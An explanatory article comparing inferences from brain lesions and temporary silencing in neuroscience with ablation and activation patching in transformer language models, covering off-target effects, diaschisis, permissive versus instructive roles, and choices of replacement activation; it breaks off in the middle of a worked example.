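# Inferring function from brain lesions and from ablation and patching in neural networks

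## What can be learned by removing a part of a brain or a network?

The lesion method is one of the oldest ways of studying the brain. A researcher examines a person or an animal with damage to one part of the brain, finds out what they can no longer do, and infers what the damaged part used to do. Researchers use a similar method to study artificial neural networks. They overwrite the output of one component of a trained network, which they call ablating it, and measure how the network's behaviour changes. Ablation is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the computations inside a network produce its behaviour.

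Lesion studies and ablation both infer what a part does from what goes wrong without it. Neuroscientists have learned over a long time how this inference can fail. Some of these failures may not occur in artificial networks, and others may occur in a different form, because an ablation takes very little compute, removes only the intended part and does no lasting damage to the network.

### Lesions and silencing

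A lesion is permanent damage to a part of the brain, caused by injury or experiment. In humans the cause is usually a stroke or a head injury, so researchers can't choose where the damage occurs. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) reviews the consequences. Strokes follow the blood vessels, so some regions are damaged often and others rarely, and the damage almost never stops at the border of a functional area. Most patients are also studied days, weeks or even years after the injury, when the rest of the brain may have reorganised.

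In animal studies, the experimenter chooses where and when to make the lesion. A surgeon can remove tissue by suction, but this tends to also cut fibres of passage, the nerve fibres that run through the area between other places. An injected toxin such as ibotenic acid kills neurons by overexciting them and spares these fibres, but the experimenter cannot easily check how far the toxin spread.

Silencing is the temporary suppression of activity in a brain area. Experimenters do it in three main ways:

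- They inject a drug such as muscimol, which acts on the receptors for the inhibitory transmitter GABA. It takes full effect in 10 to 20 minutes and wears off after a few hours.
- They cool the tissue, by pumping cold fluid through a small loop that lies against the surface of the cortex.
- They use light. In optogenetics a virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein into chosen neurons. Some of these proteins make a neuron fire when light reaches it and others keep it quiet, so an experimenter can silence an area directly or by driving its inhibitory cells. The effect can begin and end within milliseconds.

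Briefly silencing a brain area leaves the brain less time to reorganise than a lesion does, and the two methods do not always produce the same result. Bell and Bultitude cite studies of the human frontal eye fields, which help control where the eyes move. Permanent lesions there impaired oculomotor inhibition, the suppression of competing eye movements, while brief disruption by magnetic pulses through the skull enhanced it.

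### Why a deficit counts for more than activity

Recording is less harmful to the subject than removal, and it usually comes first. The researcher looks for areas whose activity changes during the task. But an area may be active because it takes part in the task, or because it receives a copy of signals used elsewhere. In proposing a common framework for interpreting brains and artificial networks, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give the example of deception. Parts of the prefrontal cortex are active while people deceive, but researchers still dispute whether those parts help cause the deception. Removal can help settle such disputes, because losing an area that plays no part in the task should leave performance unchanged.

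Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, make the same point about networks. Interpretability researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. They compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With a good enough instrument, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it.

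This preference for intervention rests on a philosophical account of causation, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Keeping everything else fixed is the hard part, because a real lesion seldom affects only its target.

*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) proposes using data from stroke patients as an outside reference for interpreting language models. It cites work in which the location of the lesion alone predicts over 60% of the variance in the severity of chronic aphasia, a lasting impairment of language. This is strong evidence that the location of the damage matters, but it falls well short of explaining what each location computes.

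### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the start of a running sum at that token's position, called the residual stream. Each later component takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output to it.

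Each layer has two kinds of components, attention heads and MLP blocks. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes how relevant the other tokens are to the current one and adds a mix of information from them, weighted by relevance. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each token that could come next.

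A forward pass is one run of the model from the input text to the logits. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so only the activations vary from one input to the next. A component's activation is the vector of numbers it outputs for a given input.

Researchers can state the function of some attention heads in a sentence. For example, Millière and Buckner describe induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If the text has "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head attends to the token after the earlier "cat" and raises the logit of "sat". Ablation and patching are meant to test claims of this kind.

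### Ablation and activation patching

To ablate a component is to replace its activation during a forward pass so that it no longer carries information about the input. The replacement can be zeros, the component's average activation or its activation on some unrelated input, and the choice affects the result. The measure is simple: performance with the component removed, minus performance of the intact model. Written out for N inputs,

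$$\Delta_C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,m_{C \leftarrow r}(x_i) - m(x_i)\,\right]$$

where *m* is the intact model's score on an input and the first term in the brackets is its score once the value *r* has replaced the activation of component *C*. A common score is the difference between two logits. Suppose the intact model prefers the right answer to a wrong one by 4 points, and by only 1 point after the ablation. The effect is then −3, a deficit.

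Activation patching is more selective than ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The activations on this prompt hold many facts, including that the sentence is English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component does harm if the component matters for any of these. To isolate the landmark, the experimenter adds a second prompt, "The Louvre is in", which differs only in the landmark. The experimenter saves the model's activations on one prompt, then runs the model on the other and replaces the chosen component's activation with the saved one. Any change in the answer has to do with the landmark. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version would instead locate where the model keeps track of the language.

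The direction of the transfer decides what the experiment tests. Call the Colosseum prompt normal and the Louvre prompt corrupted.

- If the experimenter patches a corrupted activation into the normal run and "Rome" loses its lead, the original activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising.
- If the experimenter patches a normal activation into the corrupted run and "Rome" comes back, that activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour. This is denoising.

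Noising and denoising can give different results, as an invented circuit for the phrase "Nobel Peace Prize" shows. (A circuit is a small set of components claimed to be responsible for a behaviour.) An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. Denoising the neuron alone restores it, because the neuron's saved activation already incorporates what the head did. Denoising the head alone restores nothing, because the input still lacks the word "Peace". "Sufficient" therefore means sufficient when all the model's later layers are in place and working, not sufficient by itself.

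Tests of necessity can also miss redundant components. If two heads can each deliver the same information, noising only one changes nothing, so a search that removes components one at a time will miss both. *ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of simulated nervous systems built on maps of real neural wiring, reports that components with small individual effects can be jointly necessary, which makes them difficult to find both in its own search and in the search for circuits in artificial networks. Researchers now often test necessity and sufficiency on the same material. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) does so for models that take images as well as text, and counts the examples in which replacing a concept's components destroys the right answer, those in which restoring them recovers it, and those in which both happen.

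### From a deficit to a function

It takes five steps to argue from a result such as "accuracy fell when we removed this part" to the conclusion "this part performs that function", and each step needs an assumption that the removal itself does not test.

1. **Performance fell, so the operation caused the fall.** This assumes a fair comparison with the same system, or a very similar one, in its intact state. A stroke patient may be old, or ill in other ways, and no control group matches such a patient completely.
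2. **The operation caused the fall, so the loss of the part caused it.** This assumes that the operation removed the part and did nothing else. Severed fibres of passage violate the assumption. So does a replacement activation that gives later layers false information.
3. **The loss of the part caused the fall, so the intact system uses the part for this task.** This assumes that everything left over works as it did before, so that the damaged system is the intact one minus the part. The assumption fails if a brain reorganises, or if a sudden loss of input throws a healthy area off balance. It also fails if the intervention puts a network into internal states that it never reaches on natural inputs.
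4. **The system uses the part, so the part supplies information that the task needs.** This assumes that the part does more than keep other parts in working order. Nobody can do arithmetic without a heart, and the heart does no arithmetic. A comparison between several tasks can help here.
5. **The part supplies such information, so it performs the function.** This assumes that the function, as the researcher has named it, corresponds to something real in the system, that it sits in this part rather than in many at once, and that the part does the same on inputs the researcher never tried.

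Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, find that interpretability papers often claim more than their evidence supports. If changing an activation makes a model stop refusing harmful requests, the result supports the claim that this intervention changes refusal on the prompts tested. It does not establish that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt. Similarly, ablating a circuit measures the effect of one chosen ablation, and other circuits might have passed the same test.

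### How far the analogy goes

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest statement of the analogy, as a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a complicated one. Roughly, the simple model is faithful if intervening on the network and translating the result into the simple model's terms gives the same answer as translating the intervention first and carrying it out in the simple model. The paper introduces ablation through lesion studies and then treats it as a special case of the theory.

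The case needs only three variables: the input *X*, the output *Y*, and a switch *Z* that is 1 if the experimenter has erased a concept and 0 otherwise. The researcher states in advance which degraded behaviour, *A*, should follow and for which inputs. With *N* for the intact network, the simple model is

$$Y = \begin{cases} A(x) & \text{if } Z = 1 \text{ and } x \text{ is an input for which } A \text{ is defined} \\ N(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

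For instance, erasing the concept "dog" from a network that captions pictures should make the captions of pictures with dogs worse and not change any others. If the captions of pictures with cats also get worse, the simple model is false and the ablation has not isolated the concept.

This standard is stricter than "something got worse", but it has two gaps. The first is that the switch records only that the concept is gone, and the simple model has no variable for the concept's possible values. Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation can show whether a network uses a concept but not how. Patching can go further, because the researcher can exchange one value for another and check that the answer changes to match. The other gap concerns the second assumption listed above. In the formal translation, *Z* counts as 1 whenever the component's activation differs from the one the input would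 have produced. This is true both of an activation that carries no information and of one that carries false information, so the experimenter must still show that the harm came from the loss of information and not from false information.

Millière and Buckner argue that the way networks store information limits the analogy between brain lesions and network ablation. Early researchers disabled units at random and found that performance declined gradually, much as it does in damaged brains. Targeted ablation came later, was modeled on lesion studies, and works best if each unit has one function. In practice, a neuron often encodes parts of several unrelated features, each of which is spread over many neurons. Removing that neuron then damages several features without eliminating any of them.

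Some researchers prefer to remove a feature instead of a unit. In iterative nullspace projection, they train a probe to detect a feature, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, and delete from the activations the direction that the probe relies on. They train a new probe on what remains, and repeat this until new probes can no longer detect the feature. If the model then makes more errors, it was using that information. Brain researchers have no comparable way to delete one feature and leave the neurons in place.

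He et al. add a caution from neuroscience that applies to both brains and neural networks. A part may play different roles in different tasks and contexts, so a role established in one experiment may not hold in another.

### What a network offers the experimenter

An ablation in a neural network can target one attention head at one token position, and nothing else changes at the moment of the intervention. Interventions in the brain are far less precise. An optogenetic virus may reach only a fraction of the intended cells, and researchers can't easily verify how far a drug has spread.

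The experimenter can also give the network the same input twice, once with the intervention and once without. A forward pass is deterministic, so any difference between the two outputs is due to the intervention. An animal is never in the same state on two trials, because it has learned something or grown tired in between.

Ablations are easy to repeat in a neural network because they do not change the weights. Every run starts from the intact network, so a researcher can remove each attention head in turn and then remove heads in pairs. An animal with a surgical lesion needs days or weeks to recover before testing can start, and the tissue does not grow back.

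Finally, every unit in a neural network can be inspected. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes deep learning models as closed, deterministic systems in which the causal relations between all components are known. After an ablation, the experimenter can measure how much the output of each later component changed. The same access makes it possible to patch a network by replacing its internal representation of one input with that of another. In brains, this is often technically infeasible, as He and colleagues note, although a few groups have attempted it.

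## Why can silencing a brain area disrupt a behaviour that the area does not produce?

Silencing a brain area can make an animal fail at a task even if that area contributes nothing to the task. The drug, cold or light used to silence it may affect tissue outside the target, or another area may stop working properly because it loses steady input from the silenced one. In both cases, the experimenter is likely to credit the silenced area with work that another area does.

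### Effects on tissue outside the target

A drug injected to silence a brain area is hard to confine to that area. Too small a dose leaves part of the target active, and that part may be enough to sustain the behaviour, while a larger dose may reach neighbouring areas. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, describe the same trade-off for every way of silencing the auditory cortex. Cooling, for instance, can chill blood vessels, which then cool areas outside the target. They cite a study in which researchers silenced the primary auditory cortex and a neighbouring area, the dorsal zone, separately and together. The animals had severe difficulty locating sounds only when both areas were silenced, although earlier work had attributed difficulties of that size to the loss of the primary cortex alone.

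Some researchers attach a marker to the drug so that a brain scan can show where it went. Bell and Bultitude point out that this doesn't show whether the drug took effect there. A more direct check is to inject the same dose a short distance from the target. If the behaviour persists, leakage in that direction can't explain the deficit.

Light also spreads through tissue and heats it. To control for heating, experimenters shine the same light into animals that lack the light-sensitive protein. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues did this in four mice in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity* (2025), and the light did not affect how well the mice detected faint patterns. The researchers also shielded the mice's eyes, since a mouse that sees the light may react to it.

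The light-sensitive proteins, called opsins, may also have side effects. An inhibitory opsin silences a neuron by letting ions flow across its membrane, which might alter the cell if it continues for long. To test this, Quintana and colleagues kept the light on for 40 minutes while recording from the visual cortex of three mice. Firing fell by about three quarters and returned to its earlier level after the light went off. This is good evidence against lasting damage to the silenced cells at that brightness and duration, but it doesn't show what happened in areas they did not record from.

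Manipulating a cortical area through its inhibitory cells is no simpler, because cortical neurons are so densely connected. Slonina and colleagues describe an experiment that used light to suppress one class of inhibitory cells. The light suppressed these cells in only one layer of the cortex, and cells of the same class became more active in the layers downstream.

### Severed fibres and the orbitofrontal cortex

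Damage to fibres of passage misled researchers about the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes. The standard view was that this area inhibits impulses and lets an animal change its habits. Much of the evidence came from reversal learning, in which an animal learns which of two objects hides food, and then the experimenter moves the food to the other object. Monkeys did badly at this after surgeons removed their orbitofrontal cortex by suction, and so did patients with damage in the same region.

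Rudebeck, Murray and colleagues compared suction with an injected toxin that spares such fibres. The two groups of macaques had lesions of similar size within the same anatomical boundaries, and they did the same tasks in the same apparatus. Eldridge, Mohanty and colleagues (2024), in *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage*, summarise the results for three tasks:

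- In reversal learning, suction caused a deficit and the toxin did not.
- In a test of emotion, a monkey has to reach for food near a fake snake. Again only suction changed the monkeys' behaviour.
- In a test of value, a monkey eats its fill of one food and then chooses between that food and another. An intact monkey now prefers the other food. Both kinds of lesion impaired this, by about the same amount.

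The neurons of the orbitofrontal cortex therefore seemed to matter for updating the value of a food but not for the other two tasks. Rudebeck and colleagues then tested whether cut fibres could explain the deficits on those two tasks. As Bell and Bultitude report, the team used suction on only a small part of the area, chosen to cut the fibres. These monkeys had deficits in reversal learning and emotion similar to those of monkeys that had lost the whole area.

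Eldridge and colleagues examined a candidate set of fibres, which carry acetylcholine (a chemical that modulates the activity of other neurons) through or near the orbitofrontal cortex to the anterior cingulate cortex. They removed the orbitofrontal cortex by suction on one side of the brain in three macaques, used the other side as the control, and stained the cingulate cortex for an enzyme that marks the endings of such fibres. In the front part of the cingulate, staining was clearly weaker on the operated side (p < 0.001), while in the rear part the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). The striatum, which gets most of its acetylcholine from local cells, showed no difference (p = 0.90). So the surgery did cut these fibres. The team did not test the monkeys' behaviour, because damage to one side rarely has lasting effects. It is still uncertain how much of the deficit in reversal learning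 comes from this loss and how much from other severed fibres.

The correction also may not hold for other species. *Dopaminergic control of cognitive flexibility in humans and animals* notes that many studies of rodents and New World monkeys found deficits even after lesions that spared the fibres. In *Measuring discrimination- and reversal learning in mouse models within 4 days*, toxin lesions of the orbitofrontal cortex impaired reversal but not initial learning. Even in macaques, a neighbouring region may be involved. *Behavioral flexibility is associated with changes in structure and function* compared brain scans of nine macaques before and after reversal learning and found prominent changes in the posterior orbitofrontal cortex and the adjoining insula. The macaque toxin experiments show that the animals can do reversal tasks without the central part of the orbitofrontal cortex, but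 not that the region as a whole plays no role.

Bell and Bultitude describe a similar correction in research on memory. Monkeys could no longer recognise objects after surgeons removed both the amygdala and the hippocampus, so researchers concluded that these structures store or retrieve such memories. But the surgeons removed them by suction and had to damage the surrounding cortex to reach them. Later experiments found that damaging only that cortex caused similar deficits, while using toxins to destroy the amygdala and hippocampus without damaging the cortex caused none.

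### Diaschisis

Even a lesion with clean borders can disturb the rest of the brain. *Shock, diaschisis and von Monakow* (2013) traces this idea to the middle of the 18th century, when experimenters cut animals' spinal cords and observed what later researchers called shock. Brown-Séquard extended the idea to the brain and suggested that a lesion could disrupt function in distant regions. Swelling, pressure and changes in blood flow could explain some of these effects. In 1914 the neurologist Constantin von Monakow proposed that an intact area may also stop working for a time because it has lost its connections with the damaged one. He called this diaschisis, and it helped him separate the symptoms caused by the lesion itself from temporary ones caused by its distant effects.

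Diaschisis appealed to clinicians because it could explain symptoms that the visible damage did not. According to *Diaschisis* (Carrera and Tononi, 2014), the first imaging studies, in the late 1970s, only partly confirmed that it mattered clinically. Researchers now use the word both for reduced activity in a distant area and for changes in the connections between areas. For example, after a stroke in one half of the cerebral cortex, blood flow and metabolism often fall in the opposite half of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. The stroke has not damaged the cerebellum, but it has cut off excitatory input that the cerebellum normally receives from the cortex.

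Losing input that carries no information about the task can disable an area because a neuron adds up its inputs and fires only when its voltage reaches a threshold. Such input can push the voltage closer to the threshold. Without it, the task-related inputs arrive as before but can no longer make the neuron fire. Losing inhibitory input can instead make neurons fire when they should not.

A lesion can also kill neurons in connected areas. This differs from diaschisis, in which the connected areas remain intact. Quintana and colleagues removed the primary visual cortex on one side in seven mice and found far fewer neurons on that side in the part of the thalamus that relays visual signals to that cortex. Slonina and colleagues note that such degeneration is a hallmark of a successful lesion in the auditory system. Brief silencing avoids this problem but gives the remaining areas no time to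 adjust to the loss of input.

### Motor cortex and a learned skill

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, tested whether suddenly silencing a brain area disrupts functions that other areas carry out independently. They looked for behaviours that animals can still perform after losing a particular area, and then briefly silenced that area. The behaviours also had to be ones that an injured animal would not practise by accident, because with practice it might recover by learning a new way to perform them. Practice is easier to prevent for a specialised skill than for vision, which an animal practises whenever its eyes are open.

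In the first task, rats got water for pressing a lever twice, about 700 milliseconds apart. A trial counted as successful if the interval was within 20% of the target. Each rat solved the task with its own precise sequence of paw movements. An earlier study from the same laboratory had shown that rats keep this skill after motor cortex lesions. Those rats first returned to the lever 5 to 10 days after surgery.

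Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, on the side opposite the paw each rat used most. The rats' success rate dropped steeply and their paw movements became irregular. Saline injections had no such effect. Two rats also received larger volumes of muscimol, after which they made only a few single presses and earned no rewards. Each muscimol session lasted just ten minutes, so the rats had little chance to find another way to do the task.

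The drug did more harm than the lesions even though it silenced less tissue. The lesions had removed more than 23 cubic millimetres, while in other laboratories, muscimol injections ten times as large as the standard one in this study had spread through about 4 to 14 cubic millimetres. Otchy and colleagues also compared the two interventions in a single animal, the rat that had received the lowest concentration of muscimol. It performed the skill badly under the drug, but ten days after they later destroyed its motor cortex, it performed the skill as it had before.

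Otchy and colleagues also used light to excite the motor cortex in another five rats during the task. The light caused no visible movement in a resting rat, but one second of it, starting at the first press, disrupted the skill. In three of these rats they also tried 50 milliseconds, which disrupted it too. So adding activity impaired the skill, as silencing the area had. This would make sense if lower motor areas can perform the skill without the motor cortex but not while its signals to them change abruptly. However, the circuits behind the rats' skill are not well known, so they could not look for this disturbance directly.

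### Birdsong and the area downstream

The zebra finch's song system allowed a more direct test. An adult male sings a fixed sequence of syllables. A brain area called HVC is essential for this song, and HVC's own internal activity probably generates the song's timing. HVC receives excitatory input from a smaller area, the nucleus interface (Nif).

The team first used a toxin to destroy Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. The birds began to sing again two days later, and their syllables were much the same as before. Since no bird had sung on the first day, the team could not tell whether losing Nif had briefly disrupted song. The team then silenced Nif on both sides with muscimol in five other birds. These birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had become unstructured, like the sounds of a young bird just starting to learn. Their syllable lengths resembled those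 of birds without a working HVC.

HVC lies close to Nif, so muscimol injected into Nif might have leaked into HVC. To check this, Otchy and colleagues injected the same dose 300 to 500 micrometres above Nif, closer to HVC, and the birds sang normally. In two birds they also injected a third of the dose into Nif, which disrupted song about as badly as the full dose. Together, these controls make leakage an unlikely explanation. An earlier study had silenced Nif without any obvious effect on adult song, but Otchy and colleagues consider that result tentative because the volumes of drug used were uncertain.

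If the song depends on Nif only because HVC relies on Nif's input, HVC's activity should be disrupted when Nif is lost and recover along with the song. The team implanted electrodes in 11 birds and destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while recording from HVC on the same side. Surgery usually keeps a bird from singing for a day or two, but these birds had already recovered from the implant surgery, so the team could observe the first hours after the damage. They based the main analysis on the four birds that had lost more than 80% of Nif.

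Activity in HVC dropped sharply right after the lesion. Spontaneous activity, when the birds were not singing, recovered with a time constant of about 3.4 hours, so the shortfall shrank by about 63% in that time. The birds sang again after 1.3 hours on average, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. In songs that were still recognisable, the moment-by-moment pattern of HVC activity differed markedly from the pattern before the lesion. The song was reliably back to normal by the second day, and by the third day the remaining difference in HVC was no larger than the normal drift of such recordings. The pattern recovered mostly overnight, while the overall strength of the activity during song recovered mostly during the day.

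The electric current destroyed anywhere from none to all of Nif, depending on the bird. Across all 11 birds, the more of Nif was destroyed, the less HVC's activity pattern resembled its earlier pattern (r = −0.91) and the weaker the activity was (r = −0.87). This would be expected if the loss of Nif, rather than the current itself, disturbed HVC.

The recordings were made after lesions, not muscimol injections, so the claim that muscimol in Nif disrupts HVC in the same way is an inference. It is well supported by the known connection between the two areas and by the resemblance between these birds' songs and those of birds without HVC.

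### How an area can recover without practice

Otchy and colleagues proposed that HVC recovers through homeostasis: neurons that have become too quiet make themselves easier to excite. They built a simulation of HVC as a chain of 80 groups, each of 15 neurons, in which every group excites the next. A song is complete when activity reaches the end of the chain. In simplified notation, the voltage *V* of each neuron follows

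$$C\,\frac{dV}{dt} = g_L\,(V_L - V) + I_{\text{chain}} + I_{\text{Nif}} + \text{noise}$$

where *C* is the neuron's capacity to store charge. The first term on the right is a leak that pulls the voltage back to its resting value of −60 millivolts. The two currents are the input from the previous group and the input from Nif, and the neuron fires when its voltage reaches −50 millivolts.

The paper's values show how small Nif's contribution can be. Dividing the average current from Nif, 97 nanoamperes per square centimetre, by the leak conductance, 0.1 millisiemens per square centimetre, gives a voltage shift of just under 1 millivolt. The distance from rest to threshold is 10 millivolts, so nearly all of the depolarisation comes from the chain itself. Yet without Nif input, many simulated neurons failed to fire. Others took longer to reach threshold, so activity travelled more slowly along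 the chain and often died out before the end.

Under the homeostatic rule, a neuron's threshold falls by 1 microvolt if it stays silent during a simulated song and rises by the same amount if it fires too much. After a thousand songs in which a neuron stays silent, its threshold has fallen by 1 millivolt, about as much as Nif used to contribute on average. Over several thousand songs, the chain completed its run more and more often, and faster.

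From this model, the team expected real birds to break off their songs early and sing more slowly after losing Nif, and found both effects. Songs broke off significantly more often only in birds with damage on one side, and only on the day of the lesion. The slowing lasted longer, and birds that had lost Nif on both sides still sang more slowly than before when the measurements ended after seven days. Their recovery was therefore not quite complete, and Nif may normally have some influence on tempo.

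The model shows that homeostasis could produce this recovery, but it does not show which kind of homeostasis, because two other rules, one that reduced the leak and one that strengthened the connections, gave similar results. Otchy and colleagues also do not rule out other mechanisms.

### Instructive and permissive roles

These results led Otchy and colleagues to borrow a distinction from molecular biology. An area is permissive for a behaviour if suddenly silencing the area disrupts the behaviour, even though the area provides no information essential to it. An area is instructive if it contributes essential information or computation that the rest of the system can't get elsewhere. Judging by the lesions, Nif is permissive for adult song, and the motor cortex for the practised lever skill.

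Whether an area is instructive or permissive depends on the behaviour. Nif helps young birds learn a song by imitation, and rats need their motor cortex to learn the lever skill. Each area may be instructive during learning and permissive afterwards.

Acute silencing causes a deficit in both cases, so it can't distinguish the two roles. Lesions don't always distinguish them either. Quintana and colleagues cite a study of the barrel cortex, which processes touch from a mouse's whiskers. Briefly silencing it impaired performance on a whisker task, but mice that lost it altogether recovered within about two days. Unlike the finches, these mice recovered only with experience of the task. The barrel cortex may have been permissive, or it may have been instructive and the mice learned to use another area.

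### Silencing the visual cortex briefly, continuously and briefly again

Quintana and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish these possibilities in the primary visual cortex, V1. Mice learned to lick a spout when they saw a striped patch on a screen. The researchers varied the patch's contrast and measured the detection threshold, roughly the contrast at which a mouse noticed the patch half the time.

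Conventional methods had given conflicting answers. Mice that lost V1 did much worse the next day and then recovered substantially, though not completely, within ten days. Brief silencing caused a severe deficit on the trials with light. So the team used light on the same 13 mice in three stages:

1. **Acute.** For six days, the light silenced V1 for a few seconds on a third of the trials, chosen at random.
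2. **Persistent.** For another six days, it stayed on throughout the daily session, which lasted about an hour. V1 worked normally for the rest of the day.
3. **Acute again.** The team returned to silencing V1 on a third of the trials, and analysed four days of this.

Suppose that a mouse does badly in the first stage and recovers in the second. What happens in the third then depends on the reason for the recovery:

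| Role of V1 and reason for recovery | Brief silencing in the third stage |
|---|---|
| V1 is permissive, and the area that depends on it has adjusted | No deficit |
| V1 was instructive, and the mouse has permanently switched to another area | No deficit |
| V1 is instructive, and the mouse uses another area only while V1 is unavailable | Deficit returns |

Brief silencing impaired the mice again on the first full day of the third stage, and by the fourth day their performance on silenced trials was the same as at the end of the first stage. Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is the default source of information for this task, and that mice fall back on other areas when V1 is unavailable for long enough.

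How quickly the mice recovered in the second stage is less certain, because the preprint gives conflicting statistics for that stage's first full day. According to the main text, performance under continuous light did not differ significantly from performance in earlier trials without light. According to the figure legend, it did not differ significantly from performance in the earlier silenced trials, which would mean that the mice had not yet clearly recovered. Both the text and the legend support a recovery by the sixth day.

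The argument assumes that if a downstream area had adjusted to the loss of V1, the adjustment would have lasted into the third stage. It might instead have worn off overnight, while V1 was active. Quintana and colleagues answer that the mice would then have done badly at the start of each session of continuous silencing and improved as it went on. But hit rates in the first fifth of a session were comparable to those at the end of the previous one. The downstream area might still have adjusted within a minute or two, too quickly for a dip to show up, but the results from the day between the first two stages count against this. The light was on continuously for half of that day's session, and the mice did not do significantly better than on trials with brief silencing.

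The experiment also relies on the light making V1 unavailable, but about a quarter of V1's activity remained in the team's recordings. Slonina and colleagues warn that other areas may use such residual activity as input. The mice might have learned to rely on a weak signal from V1 during continuous silencing, then stopped once the normal signal returned on most trials. However, the mice without any V1 on one side also recovered much of their sensitivity, so residual activity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

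Silencing an area for an hour a day also differs from removing it because the rest of the brain may not have time to adjust. In the finches, HVC needed hours to regain its spontaneous activity and a night or more to regain its pattern. If someone silenced Nif for an hour a day, HVC might never adjust, and the song might stay impaired throughout the second stage. The result would then be inconclusive, because the third stage is informative only if the animal has first recovered. Lesions may also set off repairs that silencing does not. Quintana and colleagues cite a study in which mice could tell tones apart again a few hours after losing their auditory cortex, but did not recover during silencing of the same length.

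As the table shows, the design is better at identifying an instructive area than a permissive one. A returning deficit is evidence that the animal normally uses the area. If no deficit returns, the area may have been permissive or the animal may have learned to do without it.

### Does recovery show that an area was never needed?

Slonina and colleagues argue that an animal may recover from a permanent lesion even if the lost area was instructive, because brains and behaviour are so adaptable that other circuits could probably take over. They are replying to researchers who have argued that recovery means the area had only a permissive role. An animal may relearn the task, use a different cue or recruit another part of the brain. V1 seems to be an example, since mice can detect contrast fairly well without it but rely on it when they have it. V1 might not count as instructive under Otchy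 and colleagues' strict definition, because the information is available elsewhere. To describe what an area does in an intact animal, it makes more sense to call the area instructive if the behaviour normally uses its information, whether or not there is a substitute.

The objection is weaker against Otchy and colleagues' own experiments. Their animals recovered without practice and regained their individual movements and songs in detail, which would be surprising if another circuit had learned the skill from scratch. But a second circuit that already held the skill before the lesion could have taken over without practice. Recordings make this unlikely in the finches, because the old pattern of activity returned in HVC, which was already known to be essential for song. There are no comparable recordings for the rats, so the evidence that their motor cortex was only permissive is weaker.

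## What should replace a removed activation?

An experimenter who removes a component from a transformer's forward pass has to choose a value to replace its output, because every later component still reads the residual stream.

Zeros seem the obvious choice because adding them to a sum doesn't change it. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, use this fact to shrink models. Cutting an attention head out of a model gives exactly the same output as replacing the head's activation with zeros. To use the head's average activation instead, they cut out the head and add a fixed vector in its place.

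But the later components were trained with that head always present, so they have no signal for a missing component, and a vector of zeros may affect them as strongly as any other unusual value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for this reason, although its own main experiments use zeros.

### Six kinds of replacement

Let *C*(*x*) be the activation of component *C* on input *x*, and let *D* be the collection of inputs that make up the task. Researchers mainly use six replacements:

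| Ablation | Replacement for *C*(*x*) | What it removes | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Everything, including whatever is the same for all inputs | Nothing |
| Gaussian noise | $C(x)+\varepsilon$, with random $\varepsilon$ | Small differences between inputs | Large differences, and the average |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}[C(x')]$ | Whatever varies across the task | The average |
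| Resample | $C(x')$, with $x'$ drawn at random from $D$ | The link between the activation and the current input | The average and the usual spread |
| Counterfactual | $C(\pi(x))$, with $\pi(x)$ a chosen partner of $x$ | Whatever differs between the partners | Whatever the partners share |
| Optimal | The constant that does least damage on $D$ | Whatever varies across the task | Any constant signal that helps |

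Counterfactual ablation is activation patching in the noising direction, like replacing the Colosseum activation with the Louvre one. Researchers have to design a partner prompt to supply the replacement activation. For a task about names, the partner may be the same sentence with other names. In another standard task, the model completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. The partner changes the first year to one ending in "01", so that any completion will do. Many tasks have no such natural partner.

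The Gaussian noise method in the table adds noise to the original activation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead replaces the entire activation with a sample from a normal distribution that has the component's own mean and standard deviation.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call an ablation total if the replacement does not depend on the current input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total. Counterfactual ablation and added noise are partial, because the replacement may still give later components information about the input.

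Even a mean can reveal the input if the experimenter computes it carelessly. Li and Janson average each component's activation separately at each token position. If only one prompt in the dataset is long enough to reach the last position, the average there is that prompt's activation. They therefore pool the positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

### A worked example

An invented network shows how much the choice can matter. One component outputs

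$$a = 10 + s, \qquad s = \pm 1$$

and the rest of the network turns this into the output

$$y = u\cdot[a>5] + (a-10), \qquad u = \pm 3$$

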